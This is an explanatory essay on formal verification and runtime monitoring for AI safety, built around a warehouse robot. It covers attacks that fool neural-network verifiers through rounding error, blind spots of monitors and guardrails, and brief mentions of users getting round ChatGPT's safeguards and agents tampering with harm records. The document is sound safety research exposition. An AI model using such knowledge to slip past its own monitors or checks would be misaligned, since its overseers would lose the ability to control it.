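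A computer's arithmetic can also differ from the arithmetic assumed in a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that an image classifier is robust on a given image. A classifier is robust on an image if no change of up to a set size in each pixel alters the classification. Most verifiers treat the computer's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of nearly every operation, and different software rounds differently.

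Jia and Rinard looked for images on which this matters:

1. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify the classifier as robust on it.
2. They used the verifier to find an image within the permitted range that came closest to being misclassified.
3. They made random changes of no more than 0.0000002 to the pixels of that second image, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors tipped it into another class.

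They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the classifier, which gives 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the verifier had wrongly ruled out. These were 16 of the 160 cases with handwritten digits and 66 of the 160 with colour photographs. One implementation, which uses a faster method of calculation with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard also tested a more cautious verifier, which overestimates what the classifier might do. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, so it happened to exclude the dangerous cases. They could still fool it by constructing a network for the purpose. They warn against trying to fix the problem by verifying a slightly larger range of changes than necessary, because an adversary may be able to enlarge the rounding error as well. They recommend modeling the rounding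 itself, or at least setting a sound limit on it.

### Why optimisation makes the errors matter more

An ordinary photograph would be very unlikely to fall within a ten-millionth of a classifier's boundary by chance. Jia and Rinard used a search procedure to produce images that close to it. An agent that chooses among plans also searches, and even without malice its search can favour plans that its environment model is wrong about.

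Suppose the robot's planner compares 100 equally good routes, and the model's errors in valuing them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. A route picked at random would have an expected error of zero, but the planner picks the route with the highest modelled value, which is the one the model overestimates most. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. So if every route passes 0.6 m from the nearest worker, and the model's estimates of that clearance have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the chosen route will appear to have about 1.1 m of clearance on average.

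More options make this worse, though slowly. The average is 1.5 standard deviations for 10 plans, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

Because real plans differ in quality, part of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is genuine. If the true values of the 100 plans vary as much as the model's errors do, the chosen plan is on average about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the model overestimates its value by the same amount. Planning with a flawed model can therefore be much better than choosing at random. The harm comes from trusting the predicted value, particularly when it must meet a safety threshold.

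Many model errors affect some plans more than others, and these errors can change which plan the agent chooses. Workers avoid the wet loading bay, so a planner whose model has no variable for water will rate the route through it as the emptiest and fastest in the building. The planner then sends the robot to the one place where it has less braking power than assumed.

Requiring a proof for every plan doesn't remove this pressure. A robot whose only goal is to obey the distance rule could keep 3 m from everything, and would have stopped safely on the wet floor, where a correct rule would have required 2.41 m. A robot designed to deliver goods as fast as the rule allows will use the whole permitted margin and accelerate when it is 1.32 m from an obstacle. A better optimiser spends more of its time at the limit of what the proof permits, where an error in the model has the largest effect.

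### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much assurance a proof provides when the model may be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. (This ε is unrelated to the robot's reaction time.) A system proven to meet its specification in the model for n steps will then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The warehouse robot makes ten decisions a second, so 1,000 steps take 100 seconds and an eight-hour shift has 288,000.

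| Chance of a model error per step | Bound for 1,000 steps | Bound for one shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | Practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.75 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.999999 | 0.9997 |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time supports almost no guarantee beyond the first few minutes. The robot may still avoid hitting anyone, because the formula gives only a lower bound. It counts every model error as a violation, even though most wet patches have nobody standing beyond them.

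The formula also applies only if ε holds at every step, given that the model has been right so far. In practice, errors cluster. If the floor is wet throughout one shift in a thousand and dry throughout the rest, the model is wrong in 0.1% of all steps, but 99.9% of shifts pass without any error. The average error rate alone does not distinguish this case from a much worse one.

Engineers would naturally estimate ε by testing. If steps were independent, about 3 million without a model error would justify 95% confidence that ε is at most one in a million. That would take the robot 83 hours of driving, or about two working weeks. But steps taken over two dry weeks are not independent, because most of them test the same dry floor. The value of ε also depends on where the robot goes, so a value measured with a cautious planner may not hold after an update that routes the robot through the loading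 bay.

### The dispute over guarantees

Some critics conclude that formal guarantees about the physical world are out of reach. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) starts with the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, flawless software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

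Dickson expects the most serious AI threats to be even harder to model, because they involve people. To predict precisely what a new virus does to someone, researchers would have to simulate years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson adds that a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, since it could have hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Anyone relying on the proof would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

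A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objects that it attacks a broader claim than its targets make. Proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses to make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. The objection is fair and applies to the robot too, since a rule about distances doesn't require a theory of injuries. But it preserves only narrow guarantees like these and gives up broad ones, such as a proof that the machine does no harm.

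Zac Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be part of a varied research portfolio, but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that many papers claim too much for it. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, holds that the limits are fundamental as well as practical, and reports ongoing work proving that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. That result concerns the hardest cases, however, and designers can often choose systems that are easier to verify. Yudkowsky and Soares think that proving a superintelligent system will behave well is probably impossible even in principle. They don't demand such a proof, because they expect these systems to cause disaster by default and so think that debating small remaining doubts is beside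 the point.

In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. They conclude that checking an action before execution, or certifying a policy, is fundamentally insufficient. This conclusion is too strong for the robot's theorem, because the theorem makes permission to accelerate depend on the current speed and gap. But the conclusion does apply to every quantity the model omits. For example, the distance rule cannot account for water if no variable represents it.

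Dalrymple and colleagues' main reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a strong argument against relying on testing alone. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, engineers can infer a low failure rate only for similar conditions, and people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The Wi-Fi handshake also supports the reply. It had been in use for 14 years without a known attack, so long experience had not revealed the missing variable, and neither had the proof.

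The reply is weaker on explicitness, because a model shows only the assumptions that someone wrote into it. The ACAS X proofs included an explicit assumption that the intruder flies straight, so other researchers could object to it and prove something better. The Wi-Fi proofs had no written assumption that a device installs each key only once, because the model left out installation. The attack was published twelve years after the proof. A formal model can still help people look for such omissions. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

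Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible, because the AI systems that people fear most can carry out complicated plans reliably. This argument shows that good predictions are possible, but a safety proof requires more. An agent needs a model that is accurate only along the path it intends to take, while a verifier needs one that covers everything that might happen. The agent's model may also be encoded in a neural network in a form nobody can read.

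Designers can at least state a guarantee together with its conditions. A warehouse manager who read "Never hits a stationary obstacle, provided it can brake at 2 m/s² or more" would think to ask about wet floors. But nothing in that statement would lead anyone to ask about forklifts, so someone still has to walk around the warehouse and look for what the model leaves out.

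## Proofs that allow for a wrong environment model

A designer who knows that the warehouse floor is sometimes wet can write a proof that covers both wet and dry floors. Suppose measurements show that the robot's braking power b is always between 1 and 3 m/s², depending on the floor and the load. At 2 m/s, the distance rule then requires a gap of 2.41 m, the value for b = 1, instead of the 1.31 m for b = 2. The extra 1.1 m is needed because the floor's condition is unknown. When the robot can brake at 3 m/s², 0.94 m would be enough.

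### One proof for many floors

A model that allows any b from 1 to 3 is nondeterministic, meaning it lists what can happen without assigning probabilities. A proof about it has to hold for every permitted value, even if the value changes during a stop, such as when the robot crosses a puddle. Stronger braking shortens the stop, so the designers only need to prove the theorem for b = 1.

This shortcut works only if one value is the worst in every respect. Hard braking protects the person in front but may topple a tall load. A proof that the robot neither hits anyone nor drops anything must cover both ends of the range.

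The robot has to be much more cautious when several things are uncertain at once. Suppose the designers also want to cover people running at 4 m/s. With b = 1, the rule for moving obstacles requires a distance of 11.2 m when the robot moves at 2 m/s. If someone is 3 m away, the robot may accelerate only while it is slower than about 0.5 m/s. People will rarely run towards the robot on a wet floor, but the proof has to cover that case like any other. If the designers also wanted to include ice, with b close to zero, no gap in the building would be large enough.

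Some of the excess caution comes from the mathematics. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps a learning system inside a safe region with a simple boundary. Such boundaries are easy to compute, but their simple shape excludes many states that are safe.

A set of models is still the most dependable remedy when the range is narrow and someone has measured it. It needs no extra sensors and no decision about when to switch to a different rule. But people who find the robot too slow may narrow the range to speed it up, without learning anything new about the floor.

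### Checking the model during operation

A less cautious design assumes an ordinary floor and uses a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the assumptions of the proof still hold. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, show how to derive the monitor from the verified model. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. An alarm that goes off when the tank overflows would be useless, so they need a condition that fails earlier. ModelPlex finds one in four steps:

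1. It starts from a proven theorem: every run of the model that begins in a permitted state stays safe.
2. It turns the theorem into a question about two successive measurements. Is there at least one run of the model that leads from the earlier values to the later ones?
3. A theorem prover works through the model and simplifies the question, removing every part that it can prove in advance.
4. The parts it can't prove are plain arithmetic conditions on the measurements. The monitor checks them during operation by inserting the current numbers.

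For the tank, let x be the last measured level, m the maximum level, f the flow the controller chose, t the time since that choice, and ε the longest time allowed between choices. The main conditions are that f is at most (m − x)/ε, that t is at most ε, and that the new level equals x + ft. If a valve sticks open, the level rises by more than ft, so the last condition fails and a fallback controller takes over.

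Real gauges and pumps are never exact, so this monitor would trigger the fallback constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add limits on sensor error, clock drift and flow variations to the model, and derive a more tolerant monitor from it. They prove that the real system is safe as long as the measurements pass every check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that the proof covers every state the model can reach, and that a satisfied monitor shows the car's current state is one of them.

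ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor, which a warehouse robot could use as follows.

| Monitor | What it checks | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the verified rules permit a command, before the motors receive it | Blocks acceleration when the gap is 1.2 m |
| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the latest measurements | Notices that 0.1 s of braking has reduced the speed by 0.1 m/s instead of 0.2 |
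| Prediction monitor | Whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next check | Blocks acceleration below a gap of 1.42 m, in case the motor delivers 2 m/s² instead of 1 |

Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for models of cruise control, trains and a ground robot, among others. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) later produced verified executable code from such models and tried it on commodity robot hardware.

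None of the three monitors makes the robot safe on the wet floor. The controller monitor approves the fatal acceleration because the rule permits it. The prediction monitor allows for a deviation only until the next check, 0.1 s later, and relies on normal braking after that. The model monitor detects the weak brakes, but after the first 0.1 s of braking the robot is still travelling at 2 m/s and needs 2 m to stop, with only 0.90 m left.

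In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain why this problem is worse for machines than for ordinary software. A monitor can discard a bad command before it takes effect, but nothing can undo a physical event. They prove that a fallback keeps the system safe if it takes over when the deviation begins. For the robot, the deviation begins when it first brakes hard, which is also the fallback action.

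They also propose modeling wheel slip by letting the actual deceleration differ from the commanded one by up to a fixed amount. If the robot commands 2 m/s² and the designers allow for an error of 1 m/s², the actual deceleration can be anywhere from 1 to 3 m/s². The required gap is again 2.41 m, so the designers have gained nothing over the cautious proof.

### Testing the brakes early

The robot can do better if it tests its brakes while it still has room. Suppose it keeps to the 2.41 m rule at first and then, with more than 2 m of clear floor ahead, brakes hard for a tenth of a second. If its speed falls from 2 to 1.8 m/s, it may switch to the shorter gap. If its speed falls only to 1.9 m/s, it can keep braking and stop within the 2 m.

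The robot has to brake hard in the test, because a wet floor supports gentle braking at 0.5 m/s² as well as a dry one does, so a gentle test would pass on both. The test also has to last long enough for the speed sensor to measure the deceleration accurately. If each speed reading can be off by 0.02 m/s, a 0.1 s test determines the deceleration only to within 0.4 m/s². After measuring 2 m/s², the robot could count on only 1.6 m/s², for which the rule requires 1.58 m. A half-second test would reduce the error to 0.08 m/s², but it would also halve the robot's speed.

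Even a perfect test applies only to the stretch of floor the robot tested. The robot may pass the test and then reach a puddle 5 m further on. To use the result there, the designers have to assume something about how suddenly floors change, or have someone mark the places that get wet. They also have to assume that the robot can always brake at 1 m/s² or more, because otherwise it might not be able to stop within 2 m when it fails the test. Monitoring therefore reduces the drawbacks of the cautious proof but doesn't replace it.

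### Learning when the model fails

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, makes the problem harder because the system deliberately tries unfamiliar actions. One solution is a "shield", a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Könighofer and colleagues write that designers can compute a shield automatically, but need a model of everything in the environment that is relevant to safety.

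*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) addresses what a learning system should do when its environment model is wrong. While observations fit the model, the system explores only actions that a verified controller permits, and the safety proof covers everything it does. Once a monitor detects a mismatch, the system stops optimizing for efficiency and tries to learn a way back to conditions the model covers. In doing so, it may take actions outside the verified set. Fulton and Platzer tested this approach on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic in front.

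The proof no longer applies when the environment doesn't match the model. Könighofer and colleagues say that guiding the system back reduces the probability of unsafe behaviour, which is weaker than a guarantee. Guiding it back may still be the best option when the verified controller has no good action to take, such as when stopping would leave the car on a railway crossing.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, restore the guarantee by giving the system several models. Each comes with its own safety proof, a controller monitor and a model monitor. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

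1. It deletes every model that can't explain what just happened.
2. It lists the actions that are safe according to all the remaining models.
3. The learning system picks one of these actions, observes the result and updates what it has learned.

By the theorem, the system never reaches an unsafe state if one of the original models is accurate and there is always some action that is safe under all the remaining models. An accurate model never conflicts with the observations, so the algorithm never deletes it. Every action the system takes is therefore safe according to that model, and the model's own proof shows that the resulting state is safe.

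Deleting a model can add permitted actions but never remove any, so a variant of the algorithm looks for experiments that would rule models out. If every wrong model can always be ruled out by an action that is safe under all the models, the probability that a wrong model remains tends to zero.

In the main experiment, a simulated car follows another, and an unknown factor changes how strongly acceleration affects the distance between them. The factor stays the same throughout an episode but may change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method, and earned more reward. In another simulation, a car crosses an intersection and then has to avoid a pedestrian, who may stay on the pavement or step onto the crossing. The algorithm restores the full set of models when the car moves from one task to the next.

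These results support the theorem, but they don't test its main assumption, because Fulton and Platzer made sure the set contained the true model. In a warehouse, the set may not contain it. Suppose the robot starts with three models, in which b is 1, 2 or 3 m/s². It keeps to a gap of 2.41 m until a braking test rules out 1 and 3, then reduces the gap to 1.31 m. If it drives onto a wet patch, the next hard stop contradicts the only model it has left. The theorem never applied, because none of the three models described a floor that changes from place to place.

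The algorithm as printed would permit every action if the set of models were empty, because no model would be left to rule any out. A sensible engineer would make the robot stop instead, but on the wet patch it would again stop too late.

The designers could add models with changing floors. Fulton and Platzer provide tools that generate variants of a model by changing its equations, controller and proof together. One adds a disturbance to the motion, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. These tools save a great deal of work, but people still have to think of the kinds of variation to include.

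### Keeping a probability for every theory

Deleting a model after one contradiction can also eliminate a correct model if the sensors are noisy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping a probability for every theory of how the world works and updating it as data arrive. Before the system acts, a "guardrail" estimates the risk of harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

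Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the member who is right may lose. If it always accepts the most pessimistic prediction, it never underestimates the risk, but one unreasonable member can block everything. They therefore use the most pessimistic prediction among theories that are still plausible.

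To decide what counts as plausible, they rank the theories by their current probability. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. Their main result for data that may depend on one another, such as a robot's successive observations, is this. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and for every possible action:

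true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

Unlucky data can lower the true theory's probability for a while, but because the data come from that theory, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. So the true theory usually stays on the list, and the most pessimistic theory on the list then predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

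Suppose the robot has two theories, that the floor is dry (prior probability 99%) and that it is wet (1%). The robot is considering accelerating towards a worker 1.32 m away, which would be harmless on a dry floor but cause a collision on a wet one. Averaging over the theories gives a collision risk of 1%. For δ = 5%, the fraction α has to be below 0.0005, so let α be 0.0004. The wet-floor theory then counts as plausible, so the guardrail puts the risk at 100% and blocks the acceleration.

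Suppose the robot tests its brakes, and the result is ten times more likely on a dry floor than on a wet one. After one such result, the probability of a wet floor is about 0.1%, which keeps the wet-floor theory on the list. After two, it is about 0.01%, so the robot drops the theory and the guardrail lets it accelerate. If the floor is wet, the chance that the robot ever drops the wet-floor theory is at most 5%.

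The result rests on strong assumptions, the most important being that the true theory has a prior probability above zero. Under Bayes' rule, a theory that starts at zero stays there whatever the data. If the real problem is spilled oil and no theory includes oil, the bound doesn't apply. The probabilities may still settle on the theories that predict the data best, but a theory can predict nearly all the data well and still be wrong about the rare events that hurt people.

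A tiny prior on the true theory is also a problem. If it is one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005, and far-fetched theories will stay on the list for a long time. Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for independent observations, in which the guardrail can use a single theory, the one with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. That bound holds once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is needed.

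They tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm pays a random reward that depends on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 theories. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes. The setup is meant to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

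With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. In this experiment, an α that small makes the agent so cautious that it is nearly useless. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems. Others include computing the probabilities for realistic theories at all, and preventing an agent from finding loopholes in a neural network that estimates them.

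The threshold for blocking an action also matters. Even a guardrail that used the true theory would offer little protection if it permitted a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps, because an agent that took that risk at every step would die in 93% of episodes.

Bengio and colleagues also consider what the word "harm" stands for. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system's records show harm. While the records are correct, data can't separate these theories, just as ordinary days didn't reveal which goal the vault system had. With a small enough α, both stay on the list. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This is an advantage over picking the single most probable theory, which might be the one about records, but someone still has to include the theory about actual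 harm.

### A gatekeeper for AI agents

The most ambitious plan for putting such methods into practice comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, sets out the programme's design as it stood at the launch. It centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks the likely consequences of another AI agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits. The gatekeeper would have three parts, all built from frontier AI models:

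- One part helps to write a mathematical model of the relevant piece of the world, together with a safety specification. Human experts audit both.
- Another searches for proofs that the probability of a violation is below some bound. A separate program, itself formally verified, checks each proof.
- The last trains a powerful AI model into a neural network that is easier to verify.

Tests cover only a finite set of questions, so Dalrymple wanted guarantees that cover an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. This is the same idea as proving the distance rule for every floor.

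The plan divided the work into three areas: a shared language for models, specifications and proofs; the machine learning; and applications such as balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains. The goal was to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The language was supposed to let experts in different fields define what kinds of things their models may contain, because Dalrymple didn't want researchers to fix this in advance. It was also supposed to let experts connect their models, so that a model of an epidemic could affect one of electricity demand.

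Two changes in the revised plan suggest where the difficulties are. The programme scheduled work on applications earlier, so that users' needs could shape the research sooner. It also began to accept risk estimates guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation or data, provided that the developers train them against adversarial cases. This makes the goal more achievable, but such an estimate can be wrong when someone relies on it.

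The human audit is the main safeguard against a wrong environment model. It would probably work well for a power grid, whose operators know its parts and have long records of its failures. Auditors of an agent that deals with the public would have to work out what the model has left out, the same problem the warehouse's designers face.

### The worker in the black coat

If a worker's black coat returns no echo to the robot's scanner, the robot measures the 8 m to the wall behind the worker and takes this for the gap. A rule that covers every floor on which the robot brakes at 1 to 3 m/s² then permits it to accelerate, since 8 m is more than enough room to stop. The model monitor detects no error, because successive measurements of the gap shrink exactly as they should while the robot approaches the wall. Several candidate models of the brakes would also permit the acceleration, and none would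 conflict with the measurements until the collision.

These methods observe the world only through the symbols in the original proof, so they can detect only errors that show up in the values of those symbols. Mitsch and Platzer prove that their tank monitor remains correct when quantities outside the model change, such as the temperature of the water. This is convenient if temperature doesn't matter, but a monitor for the robot would also ignore the height of its load if the designers had left that out of the model.

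The Bayesian method can do somewhat better if its theories have separate variables for whether a person is present and what the scanner reports, as the aisle program did with its classifier. The guardrail then accounts for the chance that the scanner missed someone, although its estimate of the risk is only as accurate as the measured rate of misses.

Researchers still consider such failures unsolved. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) calls for robots to monitor whether their own safety requirements still make sense in the current situation, and to slow down or ask a person for help when they don't.

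In the warehouse, a heat-sensitive camera might reveal the worker. The designers would have to add a variable for warm objects to the model and state how it should agree with the scanner's readings. If the camera detected something warm 2 m ahead while the scanner reported 8 m of clear floor, the monitor could stop the robot in time. The designers would still have to decide which warm shapes count as people, since a forklift's engine is warm too.

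## Neural networks as the definitions of concepts in a specification

Nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true of exactly those pictures that contain a person. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the same point about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. A formula that covered every position, shape and angle of a stop sign would be a detector, so nobody would need machine learning to build one. But a trained network is a mathematical function from images to answers, so a specification can use a network g to define "person" as whatever g classifies as a person.

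### The scale of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank safety specifications, on a scale like the one for environment models.

| Level | Safety specification | An example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Engineers train the robot to deliver quickly and forbid nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Supervisors watch trial runs and decide whether they look safe |
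| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Don't endanger anyone", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The distance to every obstacle stays above zero |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural components that tie human concepts to physical states | "If network g detects a person ahead, the robot brakes" |
| 5 | Parts that AI systems write and people audit in full | Machine-written definitions of "person" and "aisle" that engineers have checked |
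| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of physical harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | A complete account of what the staff and everyone else value |

Level 4 ranks above the distance rule because it can express more. The distance rule applies equally to a worker and a box, while a rule that uses g can require the robot to push boxes and stop for people. But the neural components at Level 4 are "uninterpreted", unlike the measurable symbols in the distance rule, which means nobody has worked out what makes g classify something as a person.

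### Verifying one network against another

Xie and colleagues want to prove that a car's controller, f, brakes for stop signs. The controller takes a camera image and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". They propose training a second network, g, only to detect stop signs, and call it a specification network. In their Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, NESAL, a property has three parts: a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition on the outputs. For the stop sign it is

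{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

If both networks receive the same image and g outputs "yes", f must output "decelerate". A program checks this for all possible images at once.

1. It gives every neuron in both networks a variable for the neuron's output.
2. For each neuron, it writes an equation that computes this output from the previous layer. In the networks that Xie and colleagues used, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and otherwise zero.
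3. It joins all the equations for f and g into one large formula in which both networks share the image's variables.
4. It adds the opposite of the desired property: g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate".
5. A solver searches for numbers that satisfy everything together. If it finds some, the image variables spell out a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the property holds for every image.

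The solver doesn't need to distinguish the controller's equations from the definition's, so Xie and colleagues could build their verifier on Marabou, an existing program for verifying single networks, without substantially changing its core.

### A sign that both networks miss

Suppose for simplicity that each network takes a single number r as input, the redness of the middle of the picture, from 0 to 1. Network g outputs "yes" if r is above 0.6, and f brakes if r is above 0.7. The solver searches for an r that is above 0.6 but no higher than 0.7, and returns 0.65.

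Someone now has to look at the picture. If it shows a slightly faded stop sign, f is wrong and needs more training. If it shows a red balloon, g is wrong, and driving on was correct. The solver can't distinguish these cases, because it has no information about signs beyond what g provides.

Suppose the engineers retrain f so that it brakes whenever r is above 0.5. A counterexample would need an r that is above 0.6 and at most 0.5, which is impossible, so the proof succeeds. But for a badly faded sign with r = 0.4, network g outputs "no" and f does not brake, so the car drives through the junction while the property still holds.

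The proof shows that f misses a real sign only if g misses it too, so f's miss rate on any set of pictures can't exceed g's. If g misses 2% of the signs on a certain road, f misses at most 2%. Engineers could measure f's miss rate directly on the same pictures, but they can examine g once and then use it to check many controllers, and the solver looks for disagreements well beyond the pictures anyone has collected.

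How many of f's faults the solver finds depends on how g differs from f. If g had learned from photographs of faded signs and output "yes" above 0.3, the solver would have returned 0.4 as a counterexample and exposed the fault in f. If engineers train both networks on the same photographs, without any faded signs, both are likely to miss such signs and the proof will succeed despite the fault. Xie and colleagues therefore call it crucial to train g on a different dataset, and also recommend a different architecture. They suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply specification networks, which would stop a manufacturer from choosing a definition that its own controller happens to satisfy.

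Designers can also bias g toward one kind of error. A network that outputs "yes" whenever something might be a stop sign will miss fewer real ones, much as a sound abstraction over-approximates a system's behavior, but it will also lead to more counterexamples in which a balloon is mistaken for a stop sign. A measured miss rate won't reveal every fault, because g may encode a wrong concept that happens to give right answers on the available data, as some systems do when they learn "reasoning shortcuts".

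### What the verifier proved

Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of property on networks that classify handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with ten classes of each. Five sets of networks and a range of thresholds gave 2,200 tasks, each with a 30-minute time limit.

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g detects a certain class, f outputs that class | Counterexamples, and one task that ran out of time | Proved for every network |
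| If an image resembles the training data, f classifies it with high confidence | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| The outputs of f and g never differ by more than a set amount | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

The networks failed most of these tasks, which is unsurprising because nobody had trained them to satisfy the properties. Of the 2,200 tasks, 50 ended in a successful proof. Xie and colleagues believe the property held because the traffic-sign images had a low resolution of 16 by 16 pixels. A property that begins "if g detects" is also true when g never detects anything, so anyone relying on such a proof should first check that g recognises real signs.

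The second property uses an autoencoder to define "realistic image". An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for images unlike its training data. The property therefore covers only images that the autoencoder reproduces closely. Without this restriction, the solver's counterexamples for digits looked like random noise, and Xie and colleagues couldn't find one that resembled the original data. The two counterexamples they show with the restriction are much more recognisable. But the restriction can also exclude realistic images, so if the autoencoder reproduces snow-covered signs badly, the proof no longer covers them.

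None of the networks had more than 105 hidden neurons, far fewer than any network that could drive a car would have. The experiments show, as intended, that existing verifiers can handle such properties.

### Concepts defined by captions

Training a separate network for every concept takes a lot of labelled data. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) instead get their definitions from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, or vectors, and the vectors of a matching picture and sentence point in similar directions. To define "metallic", they average the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in a picture is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and that average.

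The specification language compares how strongly different concepts are present in a picture. For example, if a classifier labels a picture "truck", then "wheels" should be stronger in the picture than "ears". This tests whether the classifier reaches its answer for a sensible reason.

Verifying such a rule directly would mean reasoning about all of CLIP as well as the classifier. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by learning a simple map (a matrix and a shift) from the classifier's internal vectors to CLIP's. Their classifier, a ResNet18, has a single linear layer after its internal vectors, so the problem reduces to linear inequalities that a solver can check in seconds.

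They tried this on about 26,000 images in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes. An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons. The total for all ten classes is 522. On test images of trucks, the expected comparisons held at consistently high rates, except those involving "text".

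The formal proofs were less successful. A proof needs a defined set of inputs, and the researchers used boxes around the classifier's internal vectors for images of a class. The properties held only in small regions. Every comparison held in three of the boxes, but each of those contained just one valid input. Many violations in the other boxes came from points that probably correspond to no real image, and nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic images exactly.

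Mangal and colleagues say that their verification is sound only relative to the map that gives the concepts their meaning. That map starts from the classifier's own internal vectors, which is a weakness for safety because the definitions can inherit the classifier's mistakes, just as g can share f's blind spots. In one example, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane from the picture itself, but produced "ship" when given the classifier's vector through the map. This is acceptable for explaining what a classifier responds to, but a rule built this way could easily miss a person whom the classifier had missed.

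### Checking a language model's plans

Some systems that check plans written by language models divide the work in a similar way. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one for household robots. A language model proposes a plan, and a vision-language model describes the scene in three stages: it lists the objects, examines each one for attributes such as "hot" or "made of metal", and records how the objects are arranged. A logical reasoner then compares the plan with formal safety rules and returns one of three verdicts.

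- **Safe:** the system accepts the plan.
- **Unsafe:** the reasoner turns its proof into an explanation, for instance that the microwave is on and the pot inside is metal, which could cause sparks. The language model uses this to revise the plan.
- **Unknown:** the system asks the user for the missing fact.

The third verdict is possible because the reasoner treats an unrecorded fact as unknown instead of false. The robot that took a missing echo for a clear path treated an obstacle it hadn't detected as absent.

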